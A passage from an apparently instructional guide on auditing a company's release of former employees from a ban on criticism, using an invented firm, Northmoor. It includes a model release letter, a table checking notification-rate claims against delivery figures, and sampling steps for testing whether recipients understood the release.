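3. **Read the release for new conditions.** These may include a deadline, a duty to return a form, a fresh promise of secrecy or an exception for mutual agreements.
4. **Test current templates and linked equity documents.** A company can delete a ban on criticism from its exit papers while its equity plan still lets it penalise anyone who acts against its interests.
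5. **Ask recipients what they understood.** The auditor chooses whom to ask, and does so without showing them the notice first.
6. **Take another sample after six to twelve months.** By then, new people will have left, and there may have been another tender.

For the third step, it helps to have a model to compare the company's letter with. Northmoor could send this one to former employees:

> Northmoor and every company in its group permanently release you from every promise not to criticise them, whatever agreement contains it. You may tell anyone that you made such a promise and that it has ended. You do not need to sign anything or give anything in return. We will not cancel, repurchase or restrict the sale of your equity because of anything this letter allows you to say.

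The letter uses "release" instead of "do not intend to enforce" and deals with secrecy in its second sentence. Someone with authority over each company, including the one that holds the staff's equity, should sign it. If the old agreement requires both parties to sign any change, Northmoor can add a line for the employee's signature and state that the release takes effect even if the employee doesn't sign.

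The letter covers only criticism. If the old agreement also contained an award waiver, Northmoor would have to release people from that separately. A general statement that "all unlawful terms are void" wouldn't be enough, because the reader would have to know which terms are unlawful.

### 400 people and 388 notices

In this invented example, 400 former employees signed Northmoor's ban on criticism. Northmoor has confirmed that 361 of them received the letter. It sent the letter to another 27 but has not confirmed delivery, and it has not sent the letter to the remaining 12.

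| Northmoor's claim | Do the figures support it? |
|---|---|
| "We wrote to 97% of the people affected." | Yes, 388 of 400 |
| "We informed 97% of the people affected." | No, it has confirmed delivery to 361, or 90% |
| "93% received our letter." | Only as a share of the 388 letters, since the figure leaves out the 12 people it never wrote to |
| "We have released everyone." | No, if each release takes effect by letter |
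| "Former staff know that they can speak." | No, since delivery doesn't show that anyone read or understood the letter |

Northmoor's board could make the fourth claim true in a day by signing a single release that covers all 400 people, takes effect immediately and appears on the company's website. Nobody's legal position would then depend on whether a letter arrived. The 39 people without a confirmed letter might still not know about the release, so the auditor should report the legal release and the notices separately.

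She should also find out who the 39 are. Suppose that seven of the 12 without letters have no current address on file, two left the London office and weren't on the mailing list, and three have settlements that Northmoor's lawyers held back because the promises were mutual. The seven need a search, and the two need a letter and a check for other people missing from the same list. Northmoor chose to leave out the other three. One of them is the safety researcher who settled a retaliation claim for $420,000. Hers is the most important omission, because she may know more about a skipped safety test than the other 399 people combined, and a 97% rate wouldn't show it.

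For the 27 unconfirmed letters, Northmoor can ask the administrator of its equity plan for contact details. The administrator will often have current details for anyone who still holds units, because they need the account to sell. Former colleagues may also pass on a message. If a few people still can't be reached after several attempts, the auditor can accept that and report how many.

Next, she picks 40 of the 361 confirmed recipients at random and asks each of them whether they may publicly criticise Northmoor's safeguards, whether they may say that they once promised not to, and whether the company could do anything to their equity if they did. Suppose 32 people reply and 24 answer all three questions correctly. The share of the sample who understand the release is then between 60%, if none of the other eight would have answered all three correctly, and 80%, if all of them would have.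 That suggests that between 217 and 289 of the 361 understand it, before allowing for sampling error.

The wrong answers can show what to correct. If most of the eight people who got something wrong thought they could lose their equity, Northmoor should check whether its equity plan still contains the old power to take it away. If it does, they are right to worry, and the plan is at fault. If it doesn't, a short second letter about equity may be enough.

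The early releases in the recruiter experiment suggest that individual notices can change what people do. But the auditor can't use the experiment to predict how many safety reports will follow, and a lack of new criticism doesn't mean the release failed, because former staff may have nothing to criticise.

The reviewer returns nine months later. If 60 people have left since the correction, she would need to read 38 of their agreements for a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears in three of them, so she may as well read all 60. She also compares the list of people invited to the latest tender offer with the names of anyone who has criticised Northmoor since the release.

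Until then, she might report the finding like this:

In a signed public document, Northmoor has released all 400 former employees from its ban on criticism. It has confirmed that 361 of them received individual notice. We do not know whether the other 39 are aware of the release, and some people who received notice told us they still thought their equity was at risk. We have therefore closed the finding on the wording of the agreements but kept the finding on notice open.
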